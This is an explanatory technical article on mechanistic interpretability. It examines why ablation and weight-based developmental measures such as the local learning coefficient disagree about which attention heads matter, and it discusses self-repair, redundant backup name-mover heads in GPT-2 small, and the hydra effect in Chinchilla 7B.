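# Self-repair and redundant attention heads: why ablation and developmental measures disagree about which heads matter

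## What ablation measures and what developmental measures measure

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain how a trained network computes those probabilities. Much of their work begins with localization, which means finding the parts of the network that perform a given computation. They do this in two ways. With ablation, they remove a part and measure how much worse the predictions become. With developmental measures, they examine the part's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and measure how tightly the loss, the model's prediction error, constrains them. These measures are called developmental because researchers often track them from checkpoint to checkpoint as a model trains.

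Ablation and developmental measures do not always pick out the same parts of a model. Most of the known disagreements concern attention heads, the small parallel units that move information from one position in the text to another. If removing a head changes nothing, the head may do nothing, or other heads may have compensated for its removal. If the loss constrains a head's weights but removing the head does no damage, either the head does work that ablation failed to reveal, or it does none and the developmental measure wrongly rates it as important.

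### The transformer as a sum

Language models of the kind at issue here are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer then adds to it, first through several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that works on each position separately. The running vector is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer $l$ as

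$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z^l$ is the residual stream after the layer, $a^l$ is the summed output of its attention heads and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP. Because layers only ever add, the final vector is simply the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP has contributed along the way.

The model turns that final vector into a prediction by rescaling it to a standard size and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. This gives each token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If we treat the rescaling factor as a constant, the correct token's logit is also a sum, and each head contributes one term to it.

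A head can also matter without any such share. Later heads and MLPs take the residual stream as input, so a head's output may change what they add, and some heads only prepare input for later heads.

### Ways of removing a head

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes ablation as a change made during a forward pass. The components before the target compute their outputs as usual, the experimenter replaces the target's output with a chosen value, and the rest of the network runs using that value. The usual methods differ in which value they use. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation the head's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation the head's output on some other text.

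The choice of replacement activation affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may have come to depend on that constant. Zero ablation then does damage, while mean ablation keeps the constant in place and shows that the head conveys nothing about the particular text. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer resampling from a deliberately matched prompt. Swapping in activations from a sentence about Joe Biden's country while the model completes a sentence about Angela Merkel's picks out components that handle the difference between the two people, but not components that register only that the answer should be a country.

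*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the various ablation methods on one scale. For two prompts with opposite answers, let $m$ be the midpoint between a component's activations on them and $\Delta$ the difference. Replacing the component's activation with a value $v$ is then a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. The intact model has a dose of $+1$. At $0$ the component no longer distinguishes the two answers, and at $-1$ it signals the wrong one. The dose from zero or mean ablation depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt. Two ablation scores for one head can therefore differ only because one intervention was stronger.

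Some researchers measure the damage from ablation by the fall in a token's logit. Others measure it by the rise in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The two measures are not interchangeable, and the difference matters for redundant heads.

### Direct effect and total effect

Let $Y$ be the logit of interest, $a$ the head's normal output and $\tilde a$ its replacement. Write $M(a)$ for what the other components produce in the intact model and $M(\tilde a)$ for what they produce once the replacement is in place. In this slightly simplified notation, the two effects that McGrath and colleagues take over from the theory of causal inference are

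$$\text{total effect} = Y(\tilde a, M(\tilde a)) - Y(a, M(a))$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\tilde a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a))$$

Ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect, which is the change in the output when later components can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original output. Under zero ablation, with the rescaling factor constant, the direct effect equals the negative of the head's contribution to the logit.

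McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of removing a head can be smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large. Removing a useful head takes away its share of the logit and also deprives later components of an input they may rely on, so the damage should spread. When the total effect is smaller, later components must have changed their own contributions in a way that made up part of the loss.

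Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a number:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect on the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own share. In their example a head contributes 0.5 to the logit. Ablation removes the whole 0.5, yet the logit drops by only 0.2, so the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Had the logit dropped by 0.8, the formula would give $-0.3$, and Rushing and Nanda speak in that case of downstream breakage, since later components then do worse without the head. (For a head that lowers the correct logit the signs run the other way, and a negative value is what repair looks like.)

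A small total effect next to a large direct one does not prove that the head was useful. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy system in which a component passes on its input, $x = u$, and a later component adds a correction, so that $y = x + f(x,u)$. If the later component follows the rule "add nothing if $x = u$, otherwise add $u$", setting $x$ to zero leaves the output at $u$, because the later component supplies the missing $u$. If the rule is $f = -x$, setting $x$ to zero leaves the output at zero, because the later component was already cancelling the first, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. The total effect is zero and the direct effect is $-u$ under either rule, but the ablated component had been determining the output only under the first.

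Real networks may be closer to the cancelling rule than the term "repair" suggests. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation comes from later units that already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation reduces this opposition. They model a later unit's contribution to the answer as a constant plus $\gamma$ times the dose. A unit with negative $\gamma$, which they call a counterweight, pushes against the signal in the intact model and pushes less as the signal weakens. A unit that switched on only after a loss would instead stay at its resting level and then jump. In four instruction-tuned models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 later directions had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. This is good evidence, but the task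 is narrow and the units were chosen because their weights relate to words for truth and falsehood. It remains open how much of the compensation on ordinary text follows the same rule. The term self-repair can cover both switches and counterweights, since it refers to any response of later components that restores part of the lost output.

### Self-repair and parallel redundancy

Self-repair requires that something change after the ablation. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes backup name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output only once the heads that normally do so are ablated. McGrath and colleagues use the term "hydra effect" for another example, in which a later attention layer compensates for an ablated one.

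In parallel redundancy, neither head needs to change its behavior when the other is ablated. Suppose two heads each raise the correct token's logit by 4 relative to its only serious rival, and nothing else in the model separates the two tokens. With both heads present, the margin is 8 and the loss is about 0.0003. Ablating one head reduces the margin to 4, but the loss rises only to 0.018. Ablating both leaves the model guessing between the two tokens, with a loss of 0.69. The joint ablation therefore raises the loss nearly twenty times as much as the two single ablations combined. The redundancy appears in the loss because probability saturates, meaning that further evidence hardly improves the prediction once the model is almost certain. Each ablation still reduces the logit margin by the full 4, so a researcher who recorded logits would see each head's full contribution.

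Heimersheim and Nanda compare heads that do the same work in parallel to an OR gate, in which either input is enough, so removing one has no effect. They use the same comparison for backup heads, which describes the result fairly but hides the difference in mechanism. If the surviving heads' direct effects grow after the ablation, those heads are compensating for the loss. If their direct effects stay the same and the prediction is preserved, the work was already duplicated. Heads in the same layer take the same input, so in a single forward pass one cannot respond to the removal of another, and any overlap between them has to be parallel.

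Joint ablation, by contrast, has a similar effect in both cases. Removing a head together with its backup or duplicate does far more harm than the single ablations would suggest. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) therefore warn in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that removing any one component can miss a role that several components share.

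### The local learning coefficient

Developmental measures come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, due largely to Sumio Watanabe, that deals with models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity describes a whole model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of one particular setting $w^*$, such as the weights at the end of training, on the assumption that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss $L$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of $L(w^*)$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

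$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. In plain words, it says how quickly the room for harmless changes to the weights runs out as one tolerates less and less extra loss.

For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, an example in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum fill a disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is 1. Ji and colleagues consider $(u+v)^2$, where raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss. The permitted region is then a long strip with area proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ even though there are still two parameters. In general, a direction along which the loss rises as a square adds 1/2, a direction along which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction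 that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. The coefficient is thus a weighted count of the directions that the data constrain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets a high value as meaning that there is little room around the trained weights and that a random nudge is more likely to change the loss substantially.

For questions about heads one needs the coefficient of a part. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, split the weights into those of the chosen component, $v$, and all the rest, $u$. The weight-refined coefficient is the exponent in

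$$\text{vol}\{v : L(u^*, v) - L(u^*, v^*) < \epsilon\} \propto \epsilon^{\lambda(v)}$$

It measures how tightly the loss constrains this one head while every other weight stays at its trained value. The data-refined coefficient keeps the definition of $V(\epsilon)$ but computes the loss on a different body of text $q'$:

$$\text{vol}\{w : L_{q'}(w) - L_{q'}(w^*) < \epsilon\} \propto \epsilon^{\lambda(q')}$$

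It measures how tightly a given kind of text, such as computer code, constrains the weights. Applying both refinements together measures how tightly code constrains a single head.

Wang and colleagues also interpret the coefficient $\lambda$ in terms of information. Halving the tolerance shrinks the permitted volume by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose loss is half as far from the minimum. This relationship holds in an ideal limit. In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient by drawing slightly altered weights at random and averaging the rise in loss, and Wang and colleagues trust the resulting ranking of the heads more than the values themselves.

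### Susceptibility

A learning coefficient assigns one number to a head on a whole body of text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called the susceptibility, which can be resolved down to single tokens. The susceptibility is the rate at which the expected loss attributable to one head shifts when the data distribution contains slightly more of some kind of text. The expectation is taken over small random changes to the weights, where changes that raise the loss are much less likely than changes that do not. The susceptibility is closely related to the rate at which the head's refined learning coefficient changes as the data change.

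For one token $y$ following a context $x$, the definition reduces to a covariance:

$$\chi_{(x,y)} = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\,\phi,\ \ell_{(x,y)} - L\,\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the rise in overall loss when only the head's weights change and $\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on that single token. The susceptibility asks whether the nudges to a head that hurt the model in general are also the nudges that hurt it on this token.

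The minus sign makes the convention easy to get backwards. A negative susceptibility means that harmful nudges to the head tend to make $y$ less probable, as one would expect if the head helps predict $y$. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive susceptibility means that harmful nudges tend to make $y$ more probable, so the trained head seems to lower the token's probability, which they call suppression. These interpretations apply after subtracting the head's average over tokens, because the formula includes a term that is the same for every token. A positive value is therefore positive relative to that head's usual behaviour. Baker and colleagues also advise against reading much into comparisons of magnitude across different shifts in the data, because the scale of a shift is arbitrary.

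### A long step in activations and a short step in weights

Ablation works on activations, the vectors that a head produces as the model processes text, while developmental measures work on weights. The two are closely related, though. Wang and colleagues describe the learning coefficient as a kind of ablation that uses typical small perturbations of the weights. Ji and colleagues make the connection exact by noting that changing a component's weights changes its output, and that inserting this altered output into the unmodified network reproduces the altered model's predictions.

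The remaining difference is how far, and in which directions, the two methods move the head's output. Ablation makes one large change, replacing the head's normal output with another. A developmental measure pools the effects of many small changes to the head's weights, in every direction the weights allow. Some of those directions lead to outputs that the unperturbed head never produces on any text.

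Both methods keep the model's other weights fixed, so neither shows what a model would have learned without the head. Later components still recompute their outputs with both methods. The loss used to compute a learning coefficient therefore includes their response, and in that respect the coefficient resembles a total effect.

Developmental measures are therefore not automatically immune to self-repair. If only a missing head triggered compensation, small weight changes would not trigger it, and the measure would register the head's full effect. If compensation is proportional, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, later components reduce the effect of a small change by the same fraction as a large one. Partial damping does not change the ideal coefficient in the limit, because multiplying the loss by a positive constant leaves the exponent $\lambda$ unchanged. But an estimate works at a finite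 tolerance, and it will not count a direction that compensation has flattened enough.

### Four outcomes and two readings

Any head can score high or low on each kind of measure.

| | Large ablation effect | Small ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High developmental measure** | The head does work that depends on many details of its weights | Disputed: hidden structure, or an idle head |
| **Low developmental measure** | The head does simple but important work, or the replacement value did harm of its own | The head probably does little on this text |

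A head can be indispensable, and so have a large ablation effect, yet score low on a developmental measure such as the learning coefficient, because the coefficient measures complexity rather than importance. In the small transformer that Wang and colleagues studied, heads that carry out a simple rule, such as looking up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many particular sequences.

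The disputed case is the opposite one, where the developmental measure is high but ablation finds no effect. On the first reading, the head does real work, and self-repair or parallel redundancy masks the effect of removing it. The loss $(u+v)^2$ shows how a measure based on the weights could still detect that work. Let $u$ and $v$ belong to two heads that share a job. With $v$ frozen, any movement of $u$ raises the loss, so $u$ has a coefficient of 1/2, and by the same argument so does $v$. Each head looks fully constrained, even if the other could have taken over its work. Adding up the scores of individual heads can therefore be misleading, because the two coefficients here sum to 1, while the pair together has a coefficient of only 1/2.

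On the second reading, the head is idle, meaning its output makes no difference to predictions on the text in question, whether or not other heads are present. The loss can still constrain such a head's weights. For example, a head whose output weights are all zero writes nothing, so ablating it changes no prediction, whether or not other heads are ablated too. But a small change to those weights makes the head add arbitrary vectors to the residual stream, which later layers cannot use and which raise the loss. The coefficient therefore includes these directions in its count, and leaves out only those in which the weights can change without raising the loss.

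The readings predict different results for joint ablation. A head with a hidden role should begin to matter once the experimenter also removes the components that cover for it, while an idle head should still make no difference. The first prediction is much easier to confirm than to refute, because a search that finds no effect may not have tried the right combination. A model with only 16 heads has 120 pairs of heads and more than 65,000 possible subsets.

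## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, far too many to ablate in every combination. For one narrow task, however, a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked out which heads take over when others are ablated. The team reported the finding in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and it is still the best-documented case of backup heads in a language model.

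### Indirect object identification

The natural next word after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

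The Redwood team measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They built test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. At a difference of 3.56, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

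The team traced this preference to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together carry out a task. The circuit has 26 heads. Each head's label gives its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers. At the final word "to", they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. To check that they copy names in general, the team passed names through the heads' weights and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a later method that uses only the weights and also classifies all three as name copiers.

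The S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer the name movers away from "John", the subject. They attend from "to" back to the second "John" and alter the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where the name movers attend. Their output carries information about both the repeated name and its earlier position. When the team substituted outputs in which both pieces of information pointed to "Mary", the model preferred "John" by 3.16, almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

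Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers. They also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. The Redwood team speculated that this hedging protects the model from a very high loss when it is wrong. Later researchers explained head 10.7 more fully as a case of copy suppression.

### Removing the three name movers

The team found the name movers by path patching, which measures a head's effect on the output without letting other heads respond. The experimenter runs the model on the Mary sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and stores the activations from both. The experimenter then reruns the Mary sentence, replacing the tested head's output with its output from the other version and keeping all other heads at their original outputs. The resulting change in the logit difference approximates the direct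 effect defined earlier, but it also includes the MLPs' responses. In the intact model, patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it.

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads, so the team checked whether they had missed any name movers by knocking out all three known ones at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is the indirect object. The logit difference fell by only about 5%.

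The team then repeated the path patching with the name movers still missing. Heads that had made slight positive contributions before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right answer, and 10.7 changed sign, so that it now favoured "Mary". Some S-inhibition heads also had a positive direct effect. From the remaining heads the team selected the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. An appendix sorts them by what they do in the intact model:

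| Backup heads | Behaviour before the knockout |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and write much as name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favours that name |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John"; the main text has it copying the name, the appendix has it writing negatively |

Only half of the backup heads resemble the heads they replace. Head 11.2 pushes the output toward the wrong name in the intact model, so it presumably behaves differently after the name-mover heads are knocked out.

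Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are a special case because their outputs cannot respond to the knockout. They sit in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and before the third. The knockout can still change how much their outputs affect the logits, because the later MLPs and the rescaling before the final logits both respond to it. These two heads are therefore closer to parallel redundancy than to self-repair, although the label "backup" covers them too.

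### How much of the loss the backups make up

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout with zero ablation and a single sentence template. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. The larger drop could reflect the harsher ablation, the narrower set of sentences or both. They also added up how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

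| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

Removing the name movers eliminates their direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, but the logit difference falls by only 0.28. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, the self-repair is 2.24. Parallel redundancy cannot account for this, because the logit difference would have fallen by the full 2.52 if the remaining components had not changed their outputs.

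The eight backups supply only about half of the repair. Their contribution rises by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads by 1.16. Those 133 include the negative name movers, whose negative contribution the Redwood team had already seen weaken after the knockout. Searching only for substitute name movers would miss much of the repair.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response causally affects the logit difference. With the name movers removed, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The response therefore helps maintain the logit difference. The fall is smaller than the 1.11 the backups had added, probably because other heads partly compensate for the frozen ones.

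The response is gradual. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0%, which is nearly a straight line. This looks like the proportional compensation that Ahmad and colleagues describe, which would also dampen the small weight changes used to estimate a name mover's learning coefficient. (These are averages over eight heads, which could hide thresholds in individual heads.)

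### A circuit can be faithful and still incomplete

The backups create a problem for anyone who wants to show that a circuit explains a behaviour. The usual test removes everything outside the circuit and checks that the model still performs the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* writes $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is working, and $F(M)$ for that of the whole model. A circuit is faithful if

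$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the full circuit of 26 heads this gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56. The team also tried a simpler circuit, which has the name movers but neither the backups nor the negative name movers. Its gap is only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the account that leaves out the backups is the better one.

To see what goes wrong, suppose that two identical subcircuits form an OR gate. A researcher who finds only the first has a perfectly faithful circuit and has missed half of the mechanism. The Redwood team therefore added a completeness criterion. For every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit,

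$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. A complete circuit has to match the model when both are intact and also when both suffer the same damage.

Let $K$ be the three name movers. Removing $K$ lowers the whole model's logit difference by 5%, to about 3.4. In the simpler circuit, these are the only heads that copy names to the output. If that circuit then has no preference between "Mary" and "John", its incompleteness score is also about 3.4, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. The team did find that the model far outperforms the simpler circuit when both lose a whole class of heads.

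The full circuit holds up better because the backups are part of it. In one series of tests on this circuit alone, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another then brought it down to 0.81. Head 11.2, the one that favours "John" in the intact model, accounted for the largest single step, 0.42. Heads 9.0 and 11.9, which the team tested separately, each made a difference of only 0.04. (The starting value of 2.62 does not match the 3.10 that the faithfulness gap implies, so the changes within the series are more informative than its absolute values.)

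Even so, the full circuit is not complete. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. But when the team built up $K$ one head at a time, choosing heads with a large effect at each step, some sets scored as high as 3.09. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads (which continue repeated patterns) and a head that attends to the previous token. The team could not say what such mixed sets had in common. Adding eight backups had fixed the obvious failure but not the hardest ones, since the simpler circuit did about as badly on this test.

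### What single ablations would suggest

A researcher who ablated one head at a time would get a misleading picture of both the name movers and the backups. Gong and colleagues compared the sum of the single-head effects with the effect of removing each group together:

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
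| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each name mover directly contributes 0.84 to the logit difference on average, about a third of the total. Removing a single one reduces the difference by only 0.10 on average, or 4%, because other heads compensate.

Removing a single backup head has an even smaller effect, about 0.05 on average. When Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much removing each one changed the model's predictions, none of the eight backups came in the top 20. The backups add little in the intact model, but their average effect doubles to 0.10 once the name movers are removed. A researcher who relied on the ranking alone would probably miss this and dismiss them as irrelevant to the task.

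Joint ablation reveals the redundancy only when it removes both the name movers and their backups. Removing the three name movers together reduces the logit difference by no more than the three single ablations combined, so a researcher who tested only this group would find no redundancy. The same is true of the eight backups. Removing all 11 heads reduces the logit difference by almost twice the sum of the single ablations. Even then, half of it remains, so other heads must also contribute.

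Ablating a single head is also misleading for the negative name movers. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference in the intact model, so it looks simply harmful to the task, but after the knockout it raises the logit difference.

The backup heads are also active in the intact model. From the final position, they attend to the right name with an average attention of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6 contributes +0.07 to the logit difference before the knockout and +0.21 afterwards. The Redwood team found that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and backups wrote in the direction of the correct next token, so these heads also contribute outside the IOI task.

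The Redwood team guessed that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, might have produced the backups. But they also thought training was unlikely to preserve perfectly redundant parts, and expected redundancy to be more common on a narrow slice of the training data. A backup head could therefore be nearly redundant on IOI sentences but useful on other text. It might then have a high learning coefficient on general text, even though ablating it on IOI sentences had almost no effect. In that case, the two measures would disagree partly because they used different data, and not only because of self-repair.

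### Other prompts, other models and earlier checkpoints

The same heads act as backups across different sentence templates in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew once the name movers were removed. On the standard template, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablation. On two differently worded templates, the figures were 93% and 92%. The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by their removal. When they removed these groups instead, the backups outranked other heads only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

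The list of eight is probably too short. Gong and colleagues also looked for backups without removing any heads, by picking heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, of which three were on the Redwood list and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. As a group, the five compensated for the knockout more than comparable heads did.

Averages over many sentences can also hide large differences between them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 IOI prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 7.5% of prompts with other objects. They counted any answer except the right name as a failure, so the model did not necessarily choose the other name. Still, a 5% average drop after a knockout does not guarantee that the backups work equally well on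 every sentence.

The evidence for backup heads in other models is thinner. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the main steps of the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They found many heads in the last third of the model that copy names, along with inhibition heads that steer them. The negative mover, head 19.1, has the largest direct effect of any head. It helps with the task by attending to the repeated "John" and lowering its logit. Merullo and colleagues state that every component of the original circuit is active in the larger model, but their evidence is much weaker for the backup heads than for the main circuit. They report no experiment in which they removed the movers and looked for replacements, and path patching an intact model would not reveal heads that become important only after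 a knockout.

Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads instead of its name movers, because nobody has published a list of backup name movers for those models. In all eight, removing ten more heads chosen by their method did more damage than removing ten random ones. This suggests that hidden overlap between heads is common, but does not show that other models have backup name movers.

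Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the IOI circuit through training in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the task. The heads in that role could change later. In the smallest of these models, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but other heads took its place and performance held steady.

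Tigges and colleagues consider self-repair a plausible reason for this stability, but they did not test it. During training, another head can take over a role as the weights change, whereas a backup head responds to a knockout within a single forward pass, with its weights fixed. Connecting the two would require ablating head 4.6 just before it lost its role and checking whether its successors already compensated. The study's circuits may also omit backup heads, because each was the smallest the search found with at least 80% of the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers seldom run the completeness test because it is complex and resource-intensive.

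Developmental measurements are missing for these heads. Gong and colleagues compared their method with single ablation, gradient-based estimates of ablation effects, correlations between heads' activity, and similarities between heads' weights, but not with a learning coefficient or a susceptibility. GPT-2 small would be a good model for testing one of these two measures, because joint ablation has already shown that the backup heads can be useful. If head 10.6 had a high refined learning coefficient on IOI sentences, the measure would have identified a head that single ablation misses, and the score could not be dismissed as coming from a head that does nothing. A low coefficient would be harder to interpret, because the coefficient measures complexity and copying a name is a simple operation.

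## The hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

The study of backup heads in GPT-2 small did not show whether self-repair occurs beyond one sentence pattern, or whether dropout causes it, as the Redwood team had guessed. McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a larger model on a different task. They used a model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained without dropout or any of the related methods that randomly skip whole layers.

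The task was to recall facts. Each of the 1,209 prompts joins a subject to a relation and stops before the object, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". (McGrath and colleagues give the name of the dataset as Counterfact. Ahmad and colleagues count 1,209 records in another collection, Known-Facts, so the prompts may have come from there.)

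The experiments removed whole attention layers or whole MLPs rather than single heads. Removing a whole attention layer also removes any duplicate heads in it, so parallel redundancy inside the layer cannot hide the damage. However, the experiments can show that a later layer responds, but not which of its heads do.

### Two measures that should have agreed

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. In the first, they passed the layer's output alone through the model's final rescaling and output matrix, which gives the layer's own contribution to the logit of the token the model ranks first. They kept the rescaling factor at its value from the full run. They also subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability. Apart from its sign, this measure is essentially the layer's direct effect.

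The second measure was the total effect of ablating a layer on the same token's logit. The team replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts from the dataset, ran the model each time, and averaged the 15 effects. Mean ablation would have averaged the activations first and run the model once, using a vector that perhaps no prompt produces. Individual replacements gave very different results, but on average they brought the ablated layer's own contribution close to zero.

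For most prompts and layers, the damage from ablation was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the answer, contrary to what the team had expected. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. This is partly because early layers contribute almost nothing directly, yet removing one does great damage because later layers depend on its output. The surprising case was the opposite, in which removing a layer with a large direct contribution did little damage.

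### Re-reading the later layers

To locate the response, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's contribution in the intact model, ablated one layer, and recorded the contributions again. Layers before the ablation cannot change, and the ablated layer's own contribution drops to about zero, so any other difference must come from a change in what later layers compute.

When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They concede that the myth fits loosely, since the replacement does not make up the whole loss.

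Some MLPs, by contrast, lower the logit of the model's top token in the intact model, and they lowered it by less after the ablation. In this effect, called erasure, later MLPs lower a token's logit more when an attention layer promotes that token more strongly.

The team hand-picked these first examples, which were layers with large contributions, and described the evidence as largely anecdotal. The examples also don't show how fully layer 20 replaces the ablated layer 18. Layer 20 may only restore the logit, or it may also supply information that other layers had been getting from layer 18. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once.

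### The compensatory effect

To measure the response on all the prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in every later layer. When the experimenter replaces the output of attention layer $k$ with $\tilde a^k$ on prompt $u$, the compensatory effect is

$$\text{CE}(\tilde a^k, u) = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l, u, \tilde a^k) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l, u, \tilde a^k)$$

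DE is a layer's own contribution to the top token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is its value after the ablation minus its value before. The first sum covers attention layers and the second covers MLPs. The second sum starts at $k$ because each layer's MLP runs after the attention heads and can already respond to their removal.

With the rescaling factor held constant, this is the self-repair of Rushing and Nanda's formula, traced to the layers that supply it.

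The team calculated this for every layer and every prompt. For each attention layer, they then fitted a straight line across the prompts to see how well the layer's contribution predicted the compensation for losing it. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance in compensation. On prompts where layer 23 contributed more, the later layers reliably compensated more. The 92% measures how consistent this relationship was, not the share of the logit that the model recovered.

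The slope of the line shows how much the later layers compensated. It was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so compensation was incomplete. The effect was strongest at the middle layers, where the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was weak at both ends of the model, since early layers make almost no direct contribution and the last ones have few layers after them.

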